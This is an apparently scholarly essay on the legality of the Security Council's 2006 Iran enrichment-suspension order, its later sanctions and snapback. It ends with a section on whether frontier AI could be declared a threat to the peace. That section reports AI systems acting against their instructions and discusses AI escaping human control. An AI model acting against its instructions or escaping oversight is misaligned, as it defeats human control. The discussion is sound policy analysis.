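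This practice is good evidence that the Council can bind states under Article 40. It is weaker evidence for the Iran order, because all four disputes involved fighting. In 1948, 1987 and 1990 the Council also expressly found a threat to the peace or a breach of it, which it did not do in 2006. Wood and Sthoeger conclude that the Council should use Article 40 only after such a finding, and they list the Iran resolution among a few possible exceptions in its practice.

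The judges in the Tadić case were less certain. In paragraph 33 of their 1995 decision, they wrote that whether provisional measures are mandatory is "subject to great controversy". They also described such measures as a "holding operation" with a "stand-still" or "cooling-off" effect, and compared them to emergency police action. They did not need to resolve the controversy, because they were deciding whether the Council could have created a criminal court under Article 40. But they wrote after all four of the wars just described, so the practice had evidently not settled the question for them.

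In its 1971 Namibia opinion, the International Court of Justice said that whether a resolution binds depends on its terms, the discussions that led to it, the Charter provisions it invokes and the surrounding circumstances. In resolution 1696 the Council used "demands" and "shall", invoked Chapter VII and said it intended to make the suspension mandatory. The American, British and Chinese representatives treated it as binding in the chamber. Even Coffey, who thinks the order was unlawful, accepts that its wording shows an intention to bind. The serious objections concern whether Article 40 allowed the Council to bind Iran to this particular measure.

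### A halt "without prejudice" to Iran's rights

Article 40 requires provisional measures to be "without prejudice to the rights, claims, or position of the parties concerned". Coffey argues that the order to suspend enrichment violated this clause. The dispute was largely about whether Iran could enrich uranium, so a compulsory halt stopped the activity Iran claimed a right to carry out. If Coffey is right, stronger wording would not have made the order binding, because the Council had gone beyond what Article 40 permits.

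A government can stop using a right without losing its claim to it. Iran could have turned off its centrifuges under protest and still claimed the right to run them. Neither the Council's order nor Iran's compliance would have counted against Iran in a final settlement. The preamble of resolution 1696 supports this reading, because in it the Council recalled the right of NPT members to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

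Coffey's reading would also leave the Council with very little it could order under Article 40. A ceasefire stops an army from fighting for territory its government claims, and a withdrawal makes it give up ground it holds, yet both are standard provisional measures. Wood and Sthoeger, citing a Syrian speech of 1948, acknowledge that practically any provisional measure can arguably prejudice one of the parties. The clause makes more sense as a rule about the final settlement than as a ban on interim measures that disadvantage a party.

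However, the reply works better for territory than for technology. A claim to a province is worth about as much after a year's truce as before it, but a right to develop nuclear energy is exercised over time. Engineers barred from running centrifuges in 2007 cannot recover that year of development, and some will find other work. A halt of a few weeks would do Iran little harm, but a halt of many years could remove most of the right's value while leaving the claim formally intact.

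The Council set no end date for the suspension, though it promised in paragraph 9 that Iran would avoid sanctions by complying. Spies and Burroughs described the June offer, which the Council endorsed in paragraph 4, as meant to persuade Iran to suspend enrichment indefinitely. They thought the main obstacle to talks was the requirement that Iran suspend enrichment first. The interim measure thus closely resembled what the other governments wanted from the settlement. Iran would have had to give up its strongest leverage before talks began, although Article 40 protects a party's "position" as well as its rights.

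Coffey concludes from this overlap that the Council was imposing terms of settlement. The international lawyer Terry Gill holds that the Council may not do so, and Coffey adds that it may enforce a legal settlement only when the International Court of Justice has given a binding judgment. The question depends largely on Article 1(1) of the Charter, which requires that the settlement of disputes conform with "the principles of justice and international law". The text does not apply that condition to the collective measures that the Council takes against threats to the peace. A truly interim halt counts as a collective measure, but an indefinite halt that gives one side most of what it wants begins to look like a settlement.

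Coffey also draws an argument from the Tadić decision. The judges wrote in paragraph 33 that provisional measures are not enforcement, so the exception in Article 2(7) for enforcement in domestic matters does not cover them. If enriching uranium is a domestic matter, the Council could not have stopped it under Article 40. But in 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice held that whether a matter is purely domestic depends on the development of international relations, including a state's treaties. Iran had accepted treaty obligations about its nuclear work and agreed to inspections by an international agency. It could not easily rely on a treaty right to nuclear energy and also hold that its enrichment was purely domestic.

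On 31 July 2006, the defenders of the suspension order had the better argument about the "without prejudice" clause. The Council was due to review the matter again in a month, which fits Wood and Sthoeger's description of Article 40 as a power to take immediate steps while the Council considers its response. Coffey's objection would have been much harder to answer if the Council had left an open-ended suspension in place under Article 40 for years.

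### The move to Article 41

On 23 December 2006, 145 days after the July vote, the Council adopted resolution 1737 under Article 41. The United Nations summarised the new measures as a ban on trade with Iran in sensitive nuclear material and equipment and a freeze on the assets of people and organisations supporting the programme. The Council also repeated its earlier order in stronger language, using the word "decides" and stating that Iran "shall without further delay" suspend enrichment and reprocessing. It extended the order to all heavy-water projects, including the Arak reactor.

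Article 41 lets the Council choose measures short of force "to give effect to its decisions". On one of two possible readings of the new legal basis, the trade ban and asset freeze are the measures and the suspension is the decision they enforce, which is how the Council described the sanctions. The suspension would then still rest on Article 40, and any defect in the July order would remain.

Alternatively, the suspension itself may have become a measure under Article 41. The Tadić judges observed that the article's examples, such as cutting trade or communications, are only illustrations, and that its only firm condition is that the measures not involve force. Wood and Sthoeger think that if provisional measures under Article 40 could not bind, the Council could impose the same measures under Article 41. The Article 41 reading of resolution 1737 is the better one, because the Council reissued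 the order with a new verb and a wider scope instead of merely recalling it.

On that reading, moving from Article 40 to Article 41 fixed the order's main weakness. Measures under Article 41 need not be temporary or without prejudice to the parties' rights, and they fall within the enforcement exception in Article 2(7). But the move also increased the need for a finding of threat. The Charter does not expressly require one for provisional measures, whereas Wood and Sthoeger treat it as a prerequisite for measures under Article 41. The Council still did not include one.

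Iran's defiance might itself have counted as a threat to the peace. Under Article 40 the Council "shall duly take account of failure to comply" with provisional measures, and it had previously called Libya's failure to respond to its requests a threat to the peace. Coffey answers that the Article 40 rule presupposes a valid order. Wood and Sthoeger think the rule has only a political role. They argue that the Council could have acted under its other Chapter VII powers anyway, but that a refusal helps it justify action against a state that members might not otherwise have regarded as an antagonist.

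Defiance is better treated as evidence of danger than as the danger itself. When a state accepts sanctions to keep an activity going, others learn more about how much it values the activity than about why. Before the July vote, Iran had made clear that it would not obey any order to suspend, because it considered enrichment its right. A government with a purely civilian programme and a strong sense of grievance could have done the same. The refusal should therefore have changed the Council's estimate of Iran's intentions only a little, although it did mean that the centrifuge work, and any risk it carried, would continue.

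### How long the provisional demand lasted

| Date | Days since the order | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July 2006 | 0 | Resolution 1696 demands a suspension under Article 40 |
| 31 August 2006 | 31 | IAEA report due |
| 23 December 2006 | 145 | Resolution 1737 repeats the order under Article 41 |
| 9 June 2010 | 1,409 | Resolution 1929 imposes the last major round of sanctions |
| 20 January 2014 | 2,730 | An interim deal between Iran and six governments takes effect |
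| 20 July 2015 | 3,276 | Resolution 2231 provides for the end of the earlier resolutions |
| 16 January 2016 | 3,456 | The earlier resolutions terminate |

The demand stayed in force for almost nine and a half years but rested on Article 40 alone for 145 days, about 4% of that time. Wood and Sthoeger point out that resolution 2231 released Iran from its obligations under resolution 1696 as well as from the later sanctions, so the July order had never formally lapsed.

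Iran kept its centrifuges running throughout these nine years, so the order lasted as long as it did partly because Iran defied it and partly because the Council persisted. If Iran had complied in August 2006, the talks might have ended the suspension much sooner. But an order should be judged by what it required, and this one required a halt with no fixed end date.

In its last two years, the order also conflicted with what the permanent members were doing, and it had become something to bargain with. Under the interim deal of 2014, they and Germany accepted that Iran would continue enriching uranium up to 5% during the negotiations, although the Council's resolutions still prohibited all enrichment. If snapback restored the order in 2025, a provisional demand from the summer of 2006 binds Iran again.

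### The drafter's choices

The verb is the easiest choice to get right. "Decides that" followed by "shall" leaves little doubt that an order is binding, whereas reading "demands" as binding requires support from the preamble, the debate and the Charter provisions cited. If a resolution uses several verbs, the target state will probably treat everything under "calls upon" as optional. In resolution 1696, the access that inspectors needed most fell under "calls upon".

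Article 40 suits a short halt that leaves the final settlement open, but it invites the objections about prejudice and domestic affairs. Article 41 can support a long halt, but only if the Council finds a threat. The Council does not have to begin with Article 40, because the governments that negotiated the Charter in 1945 agreed that it need not follow a fixed order. A drafter could also write "acting under Chapter VII" without naming an article, which would let the Council rely on whichever power fits. The drawback is political, because a general reference to Chapter VII would not have reassured Russia.

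An order with too narrow a scope leaves other routes open, as resolution 1696 did in July 2006 by not covering the Arak reactor. A broad but vague order causes disputes about what it covers. The Paris Agreement had ended one such dispute by listing the activities to be suspended, but the Council used the term "enrichment-related" in resolution 1696 without repeating that list, assuming that everyone knew what the term meant.

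An interim order needs a compliance date and an expiry date. A compliance date that looks arbitrary makes the order seem like a pretext. The expiry date matters even more because of the veto. An open-ended order stays in force if any permanent member vetoes the resolution to lift it, while an order that lapses after, say, 180 days ends if any permanent member vetoes its renewal. An order that expires is easier to defend as provisional, but the target state may wait for it to lapse, especially if it has a friend among the permanent members. The drafter could reduce that temptation by making the period long enough for the inspectors to finish a defined piece of work.

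The verifier must be able to detect what the order forbids. IAEA inspectors could check whether the declared centrifuges at Natanz were turning, but without the Additional Protocol they had much less chance of detecting centrifuge research in an undeclared workshop. The Council forbade that research but did not bind Iran to the access needed to check on it. Even if Iran had obeyed completely, the IAEA might have had to report that it could not confirm the suspension. A drafter can avoid this by limiting the order to what inspectors can already verify or by making the extra access as binding as the halt.

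A threat of automatic sanctions carries more weight with the target, but reluctant members are less likely to vote for it. In paragraph 8 the Council expressed only an intention to impose sanctions and underlined that "further decisions will be required". This helped secure Russian and Chinese votes in July, but after Iran refused, the members had to negotiate the sanctions from the beginning and did not adopt them until 114 days after the August deadline. In 1990 the Council had imposed sanctions on Iraq four days after demanding under Article 40 that it leave Kuwait.

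## What would restore confidence, and whether the suspicion was right

In July 2006 the Council told Iran how to avoid sanctions but not what evidence would end the enrichment suspension. When it imposed sanctions that December, it also set out two stages for lifting them. It would suspend the sanctions for as long as Iran verifiably stopped enriching, a promise that Russia's representative stressed in the Security Council debate. It would end them once it determined that Iran had met all the demands of the Council and the IAEA Board. These terms did not cover the order to stop enriching, which was in a separate paragraph, and the Council set no condition for lifting that order.

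Six governments came closer to setting a test for restored confidence in their offer of June 2006. The text published by the Acronym Institute required Iran to cooperate fully on the outstanding issues, suspend enrichment during the talks and resume implementing the Additional Protocol. The moratorium on enrichment could be reviewed later, but first the IAEA would have to confirm that it had resolved every outstanding issue and that Iran had no undeclared nuclear activities or material. International confidence would also have to return. Inspectors could report on the issues and material, but only governments could say whether they were confident, so a government that opposed Iranian enrichment for other reasons could withhold its confidence indefinitely.

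Iran also had to explain its past. The Institute for Science and International Security (2025), an American research group that favoured a new referral, quoted the Board's September 2005 request that the agency "reconstruct the history and nature of all aspects" of Iran's earlier nuclear work. Such an inquiry has no clear end point, because each answer can raise a new question.

### The broader conclusion

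The IAEA has a standard finding that comes close to what the Council wanted. Each year it draws a conclusion about every state with a safeguards agreement, and the IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions* explains how. For a state like Iran, with a comprehensive agreement but no Additional Protocol in force, the most it can conclude is that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. If the state also has a protocol in force, the agency can conclude that *all* nuclear material did. This is the "broader conclusion". To reach it, the agency must have completed its evaluations and found no indication of:

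- diversion of declared material,
- undeclared production or processing at declared sites, or
- undeclared nuclear material or activities anywhere in the state.

The agency must also have done enough inspection work and followed up any anomalies. According to NTI's *IAEA Safeguards*, it developed this approach after inspectors discovered undeclared activities in Iraq and North Korea in the 1990s. Before that, its annual conclusions covered only the material that states had placed under safeguards.

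"No indication" is weaker than proof of absence, which nobody could provide for a country of 1.6 million square kilometres. A search that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would probably have found something that was there. The IAEA wrote in November 2011 that it could not give credible assurance about undeclared material "unless and until" Iran cooperated, including by implementing the protocol. The Council had still not clearly made the protocol compulsory. In 2010 it reaffirmed that Iran had to give access to all the sites, people and documents the agency requested, but again only "called upon" Iran to follow the protocol.

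Even full access does not bring a quick result. For 2024, the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 of the 137 states with both agreements in force. For another 61, it could vouch only for declared material. A state can also lose the conclusion, and *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (IAEA, 2020) records one such case. Like the unfinished evaluations of 2004, the lack of a broader conclusion cannot by itself justify a halt. Reaching that conclusion makes more sense as a condition for lifting a halt that the Council imposed for other reasons, and even then the state could wait many years.

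### The work plan of 2007

In August 2007 Iran and the agency tried to limit the open-ended inquiry to a fixed list of subjects. The work plan, which the IAEA (2007) circulated at Iran's request, covered six: the plutonium experiments, the P-1 and P-2 centrifuges, enriched particles at a technical university, the document on uranium metal, polonium-210 and the Gchine uranium mine. Iran would discuss polonium only after the agency had closed the earlier files, and the mine only after polonium. The agency promised to give Iran all its remaining questions and to ask no others. Once the plan was complete, it would apply safeguards "in a routine manner".

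Albright and Shire (2007), in *A Flawed IAEA-Iran Agreement on Resolving Outstanding Issues*, urged Board members to seek clarification of the plan. Its promise of no further questions was a weakness, because inspectors cannot know what else to ask until they hear the answers. But the plan also set a point at which Iran would have done enough, which the Council had not done.

By February 2008 the agency regarded all six subjects as closed, completed or no longer outstanding. It found Iran's earlier statements on plutonium consistent with its own findings, although the measurements had looked wrong in 2006. So several of the doubts before the Council when it ordered the suspension turned out to have acceptable answers.

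The plan dealt separately with the "alleged studies", the agency's name for the intelligence on the Green Salt Project and its suspected links to weapons work. Iran agreed only to review these and give its assessment. In May 2008 it sent 117 pages that confirmed some names of people, places and organisations but again dismissed the allegations as based on forgeries. According to the IAEA, Iran did not engage substantively on the matter after August 2008. In 2011 Iran offered to receive questions once the agency declared the plan fully implemented. The agency refused because it still had concerns about possible military work.

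### What American intelligence concluded

The United States voted for the 2006 order after its intelligence agencies had judged in 2005, with "high confidence", that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons, as the Carnegie Endowment noted. In November 2007 they judged, again with high confidence, that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003.

*The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities* (Treverton 2013), a study for the CIA, describes how the analysts' view changed. A draft in June 2007 largely repeated the 2005 judgment. New intelligence then led the analysts to reassess their older evidence and consider whether Iran was feeding them disinformation. A footnote in the final estimate limited "nuclear weapons program" to weapon design and covert uranium work, leaving out the declared enrichment plants. The analysts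 also judged, with moderate-to-high confidence, that Iran was at least keeping open the option of building a weapon.

The estimate badly damaged John Bolton's argument in the Council. If the estimate was right, the "nuclear weapons programme" he described as a fact in July 2006 had stopped almost three years earlier. It did much less damage to the British argument about enrichment, concealment and unanswered questions. Treverton pointed out that how soon Iran could have a bomb would depend more on the supply of fissile material than on weapon design. President George W. Bush complained that momentum for sanctions had faded, but the Council adopted another round in March 2008 without a vote against. Most members had evidently not based their position on a belief that Iran had an active weapons programme.

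The analysts attributed the 2003 halt mainly to international pressure. Henry Kissinger thought the American invasion of Iraq might explain it. Iran stopped before the Council had ordered anything, so we can't learn from the halt whether a Council order works.

### The findings of 2011 and 2015

In November 2011 the IAEA published an annex on possible weapons work. It drew on more than a thousand pages of documents on the alleged studies, information from more than ten states, and the agency's own interviews and satellite images. The information, which the agency judged "overall, credible", indicated that Iran had run a structured programme before the end of 2003 and that some of the work might still be going on. The agency had learned of the alleged studies in 2005, so the Council had some of this evidence in 2006, but nobody had yet established how reliable it was.

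The agency also reported newer concealment. In September 2009 Iran had disclosed a third enrichment plant, Fordow, under construction at a defence site near Qom and meant for about 3,000 centrifuges. This supported both Britain's warning that Iran could use skills learned at Natanz in a hidden plant and ElBaradei's objection that a halt at Natanz would do nothing to reveal one.

The IAEA completed its inquiry on 2 December 2015. Its *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) concluded that Iran had coordinated a range of activities relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and that some continued afterwards without coordination. None of the activities went beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills. The agency had no credible indications that such work took place after 2009 or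 that Iran had diverted nuclear material to it.

Some of the evidence weakened the case against Iran. The process design in the Green Salt papers was technically flawed and worse than the one Iran already had in its declared programme. The agency could not trace any activity directly to the uranium metal document that had worried it in 2006. But it also found that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive device on computers before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009, a period that includes July 2006. The calculations were incomplete and fragmented.

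Parchin remained the most contested site. Inspectors had seen nothing unusual at this military site in 2005, but satellite images indicated that Iran had installed a large cylinder there in 2000, possibly a chamber for explosive tests. After the agency asked for access to the location in February 2012, Iran demolished five structures and scraped the ground over a wide area. Iran said the main building had always stored chemicals for explosives, but samples taken in 2015 showed no trace of those chemicals. The agency concluded that Iran's work at the site after the request had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened there.

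### Whether the suspicion was right

On this evidence, the governments that distrusted Iran in 2006 were right that it was hiding past weapons research, but those that asserted a continuing, organised weapons programme were probably wrong. The later findings also support the Board's decision to treat concealment as a reason for doubt, since Iran had hidden weapons research as well as its centrifuge tests.

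They do not make the 2006 decision right in retrospect. The Council had to act on Iran's record, its enrichment work, the questions it had left unanswered and some unauthenticated documents. Whether a suspicion turns out to be true does not settle whether it was reasonable to act on it. It is also hard to say how much harm the halt would have prevented. Iran ignored the order for nine years without building a bomb, but sanctions, sabotage and negotiations may have held it back.

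The 2015 assessment was not final either, since new evidence may lead inspectors to reject an answer they had accepted. In 2011 inspectors measured 19.8 kg less material from old uranium metal experiments than Iran had declared. In 2014 the agency decided that the difference fell within measurement uncertainty. But by 2025, when the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, uranium from those experiments was once more among the unresolved matters.

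### An exit by negotiation

ElBaradei had predicted how the dispute would end when he said, in the IAEA's *Transcript of the Director General´s Press Statement on Iran* (2005), that many of the issues concerned regional security and economic relations and "could only be resolved through negotiation".

The Council unanimously adopted resolution 2231 on 20 July 2015, six days after Iran and six governments concluded their nuclear deal and 135 days before the IAEA delivered its final assessment. Under it, the earlier Iran resolutions would terminate once the IAEA verified a list of physical steps, none of which resolved questions about what Iran had done in 2003. Iran had to cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000, reduce its stock of low-enriched uranium to 300 kg and disable the core of the Arak reactor.

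The agency's inquiry ran alongside on a fixed timetable. Iran submitted explanations by 15 August, technical meetings and visits ended by 15 October, and the Director General had to report by 15 December. Iran met every deadline, but it could have done so without giving true answers. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities* notes that Iran did not fully answer the agency's questions, and that the deal could not take effect until the Board closed the file. The Board closed it on 15 December, and the old resolutions terminated a month later.

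This trade made sense because limits on centrifuges and uranium lengthen the time Iran would need to make a bomb, whatever its leaders intend, and inspectors can count both. With more warning, other governments need less confidence in Iran's motives. The drawback was that Iran never had to give a truthful history, which left later inspectors with some of the same gaps in their knowledge.

Resolution 2231 kept the broader conclusion as an incentive. Several remaining restrictions, such as those on missile-related trade, would end on fixed dates, or sooner if the agency reached the conclusion for Iran. The blog post *Broader Conclusion that all nuclear material remains in peaceful activities* (2025) argues that Iran must have asked for this clause because it expected its protocol to be permanently in force. This is a plausible guess about the negotiations. The United States left the deal in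 2018, Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021, and the agency never reached the conclusion.

### How snapback revived the order

The Western governments had agreed to lift the old resolutions only if Russia and China could not veto their return. Under paragraph 11 of resolution 2231, a state participating in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the old measures terminated. If it did not, paragraph 12 brought them back as they had applied before. Any permanent member could therefore restore the measures by vetoing that resolution.

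France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a draft to keep the measures terminated failed, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deadline by six months failed by the same margin. In the Western account, the six earlier resolutions, including the 2006 demand to suspend enrichment, took effect again at the end of 27 September, Greenwich time. That November, *U.S. Statement* (2025) described them as "back in effect", and the Arms Control Association also treats them as reimposed.

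Iran, Russia and China argue that the notice was void. They say the three European governments had broken the deal themselves, for instance by keeping sanctions they were due to lift in October 2023, and had not completed its dispute procedure. They add that resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. The last argument depends on the others, because under paragraph 9 the resolution would not expire if the old measures had already returned.

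The text favours the Europeans. Paragraph 11 requires a notice from a participant but does not require that the participant has kept all its own promises. In paragraph 10 the Council only "encourages" participants to use the dispute procedure. Most Council members rejected the United States' attempt to trigger snapback in 2020 because the United States had left the deal, but the three Europeans had stayed in. The Europeans' opponents have a better argument from general principle. The International Court of Justice held in its Namibia opinion that a party that does not fulfil its own obligations cannot keep the rights it claims from the relationship. It is debatable whether delayed sanctions relief was a serious enough failure for this principle to apply, particularly since Iran had by then gone far beyond the deal's enrichment limits.

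If the order to suspend enrichment did return, it again has no end date, and France, the United Kingdom or the United States could veto any resolution to lift it. In November 2025 Iran's foreign minister said that enrichment had stopped because the plants had been bombed. Inspectors could not enter the plants to check, so even an actual halt did little to restore confidence.

### A rule for deciding under doubt

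The Council could reasonably order a halt without believing that a weapons programme was likely. The calculation below illustrates this with invented numbers.

Let *p* be the probability that a state has a weapons programme that others will miss unless they halt its nuclear work. Let *C* be the harm from a needless halt and *L* the harm from a missed programme. A halt has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*C*, because it is needless only if there is no such programme. Doing nothing has an expected harm of *pL*. The halt is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, that is, when *p* exceeds *C*/(*C* + *L*).

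| Loss from a missed programme | Halt is worthwhile when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|
| Equal to *C* | 50% |
| 4 × *C* | 20% |
| 9 × *C* | 10% |
| 99 × *C* | 1% |
| 999 × *C* | 0.1% |

Under the same rule, the value of an inspection that finds nothing depends on how likely it was to detect a real programme. Suppose that *L* is nine times *C* and the Council starts with *p* at 20%, so a halt is worthwhile. If inspectors had a 30% chance of detecting a real programme and found nothing, *p* falls to about 15% and the halt should continue. If they had an 80% chance, *p* falls to about 5% and the Council should lift it. A state that wants the halt to end therefore gains more from giving inspectors better access than from repeating its denials.

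The 10% threshold also depends on the halt preventing the whole loss. If a halt would prevent only half of it, the threshold rises to about 18%, and if only a tenth, to about 53%. ElBaradei made this kind of objection to the halt at Natanz, and a halt that the state ignores prevents even less.

Much of the disagreement in 2006 was about *L*, which no inspector can measure. The United States and Britain put a very high value on preventing an Iranian bomb, while Iran would bear most of *C*. If Iran's rivals set *L*, the calculation could make a political preference look like a technical result. A large enough *L* also justifies a halt almost anywhere. If *L* is 999 times *C*, the threshold is a one-in-a-thousand suspicion, and few countries with centrifuges could reliably stay below it. New evidence would then hardly matter, because even a change of view as large as the American one in 2007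 might leave *p* above the threshold.

According to Treverton, that episode led Stephen Hadley, Bush's national security adviser, to suggest that analysts tie their confidence in a judgment to how much its subject matters. That would help a Council member see why enrichment deserved attention even if weapon design had stopped. To prevent abuse, governments should state *C* and *L* openly, apply the same values to comparable states and count the indirect harms of a halt. In 2006 those harms included the loss of inspections that Iran ended after the Board referred it to the Council.

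### Who should have to prove what

Iran complained mainly that the Council had reversed the burden of proof. An accuser normally has to prove a charge, but Iran had to show that it had no secret programme. Even an innocent state may be unable to do that. When Iraq could not fully account for its old weapons stockpiles, some governments wrongly took the gaps as evidence that it still had them.

The argument for making the accused state resolve doubts is that it holds the evidence. Only Iran could open its workshops, produce its purchase records and let its scientists speak. If a state under inspection always got the benefit of the doubt, a government that destroyed its records would do better than one that kept them.

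International law offers a middle position. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and Britain took Albania to the International Court of Justice. The court held in the *Corfu Channel* case (1949) that Albania's control over its territory did not shift the burden of proof. But because that control prevented Britain from gathering direct evidence, the court let Britain rely more freely on inference, provided the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. The Council was not judging Iran's guilt, so it could act on much weaker evidence, but the case still shows that a state can have a duty to produce evidence without losing every dispute in which the evidence is incomplete.

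On that approach, the accusers had to show why Iran deserved more suspicion than other states, and Iran's long concealment met that requirement. Iran then had to provide the records and access within its control. The agency could fairly draw an adverse conclusion from the demolition at Parchin, but it had much less reason to draw one from Iran's failure to produce minutes of meetings in the 1980s, which Iran might never have kept.

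The accusers also owed Iran a fair chance to answer. In May 2008 ElBaradei reported that the agency did not hold some of the documents on which it was questioning Iran, so it could not give them to Iran. Iran had good reason to object, even though the agency later judged the information credible. A state cannot convincingly rebut a document it could not examine, so its failure to do so should not prolong a halt.

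## Whether frontier AI work could be found a threat to the peace

The case against Iran began with a government that had misled inspectors who had a treaty right to question it. With frontier AI, by contrast, the heads of two leading AI companies warned the Council about their own industry on 23 September 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that "we could lose control of the future to AI", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI could endanger humanity as a whole if people managed it poorly (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026).

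The Council could treat frontier AI as it treated Iran only if most of its members accepted a reason for distrust and it found that the situation threatened the peace. The law gives the Council wide discretion to find a threat, but the distrust would be harder to establish because no international body has the right to inspect AI companies as the IAEA inspects nuclear plants.

### The legal case for a finding

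Article 39 does not define a threat to the peace or mention weapons or armies. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) describes the Charter as technology-neutral, because its main provisions on peace and security concern effects, whatever the means. The International Court of Justice took the same view of the rules on force in 1996, holding that they apply "regardless of the weapons employed". The Council has found an Ebola outbreak to be a threat, so the fact that AI is software would not by itself prevent a similar finding.

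The Council has also acted without proof of hostile intent, in Iran's case and others. This matters even more for AI, because a company could train a system for ordinary commercial reasons and then lose control of it. If Article 39 required intent, the Council could act against an army or a terrorist group that misused AI but could not respond to such an accident.

Most frontier developers are private companies and the Charter binds states, but the Council can order governments to control what companies do on their territory. It did this in resolution 1540 for materials used in weapons of mass destruction, and it does something similar when it tells states to freeze a company's assets. An order about AI training would go to the governments of the countries where the developers and their data centres are.

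According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued in September that AI makes dual-use expertise, knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses, easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. The Council has long held that the spread of biological and chemical weapons threatens the peace, so to find a threat on this basis it would not have to accept that AI systems could escape human control. But the French argument mainly supports controls on who can use dangerous capabilities. It gives less support to stopping the training of new systems, unless those controls cannot work once a system exists.

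A government that hosts AI companies could argue that the matter is domestic and that Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening. Iran could not easily argue this about enrichment, since it had accepted treaty duties and inspections. No comparable treaty covers the training of an AI system, so the argument is stronger for AI. It would still fail against enforcement measures under Chapter VII, which Article 2(7) exempts. It also becomes less convincing when a system trained in one country breaks into computers in another.

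A Council finding that AI might one day escape human control would invite the objection that Article 39 requires a threat to exist already. The Council could instead word its finding like the Libyan resolution, which treated a failure to demonstrate something as the threat. It might determine that training systems above a stated level of capability is a threat to the peace while their developers cannot demonstrate the ability to control them. The lack of a demonstration is a present fact that others can check, but the Council would still have to explain why it was dangerous.

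### A speculative danger

Opponents of a finding would first argue that the danger is uncertain. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, told the Council in September 2025 that if past trends continued, some AI systems could surpass most humans at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years (transcript in United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). He said that without scientific guarantees of safety, such systems might then "operate irreversibly outside of anyone's control". He asked governments to plan for these possibilities "even if their probability is small".

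A small chance of losing control of the future is a good reason to plan, but it is an awkward basis for a determination under Article 39. The objections that Judge Gros and the sub-committee on Franco's Spain raised to acting on remote dangers apply here. A supporter could answer that even a small chance of such a loss outweighs the drawbacks of a pause. But as in the calculation for Iran, a large enough loss would then justify a halt on almost any suspicion, so someone has to show that the probability is more than a guess.

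A year later Bengio told the Council that "the dangers are real and imminent", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Between the two speeches AI systems became much more capable, and some acted against their instructions outside the laboratory. Those events make the danger less speculative, but they do not show how likely an irreversible loss of control is, and well-informed people still disagree widely about that.

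Some researchers accept that AI is transformative but would not respond by halting its development. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this leads to superintelligence. They urge institutional reform and call societal resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence.

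If they are right about the pace, governments have time to prepare, and a halt would sacrifice a great deal relative to the harm it prevented. Their argument is strongest for harms that a society can absorb and repair, such as attacks on hospital computers, and weaker for Bengio's worst case, an irreversible loss of control. It is also more relevant to the Council's choice of remedy than to whether it can find a threat. The Council could determine that uncontrolled AI development threatens the peace and respond by requiring every state to protect its critical systems, much as it required national controls in resolution 1540.

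### No broken promise, and no particular crisis

Iran had broken a binding safeguards agreement before the Board reported it. No treaty limits the training of AI systems, so neither a developer nor its government has broken one by continuing. In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had undertaken to secure their models better and that serious accidents happened anyway. These were voluntary commitments by companies, closer to Iran's voluntary suspension of 2003 than to its safeguards agreement. If a company breaks such a commitment, others have a reason to doubt its next one, but its government has not violated any duty to other states.

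The lack of a breach would not legally prevent the Council from finding that frontier AI work threatens the peace. Article 39 does not mention breaches, and Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had broken no rule when the Council called the Ebola outbreak a threat. In practice, though, Iran's breaches explained why the Council acted against Iran but not against Brazil or Japan. Without a breach or some other distinguishing fact, the Council would have no obvious way to tell a dangerous AI project from the many others.

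A related objection is that the UN's founders gave the Council emergency powers for particular crises, and that general rules for a technology belong in treaties or the General Assembly. Critics said this about resolution 1540, and Russia and India said it about climate change. An order to halt AI training would go further than resolution 1540, because it would stop lawful work instead of requiring states to regulate private traffic in weapons materials.

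Frontier AI, however, is a more specific subject than climate change. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford University, told the Council at the 2025 meeting that a handful of companies in a few countries build the most advanced models. The Council could describe that activity quite precisely, as it described enrichment in Iran. But most of the work takes place in the United States and China, so a precise description would plainly cover the conduct of two permanent members, either of which could veto the finding.

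Only one of these objections, that the danger is remote, could make a finding unlawful, and it probably would not, because the legal limits on the Council are loose. The other objections are mostly about whether the finding would be fair and whether anyone would accept it.

### What lost confidence would mean

The IAEA Board lacked confidence in 2005 because it could not rely on Iran's account of its own programme. A government worried about frontier AI might distrust a rival government's intentions or a company's honesty. It might also doubt that anyone can control the systems, which was the briefers' main concern in September 2026.

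Doubt about whether AI can be controlled differs from the doubt about Iran because the developer may share it. Iranian officials knew whether they had a secret enrichment plant, and could have settled the question by telling the truth and letting inspectors into the relevant sites. An AI company may not know how its next model will behave, so it could hand over every document it holds without settling whether the model can be controlled. To restore confidence, it would need to show that it has a working method of control.

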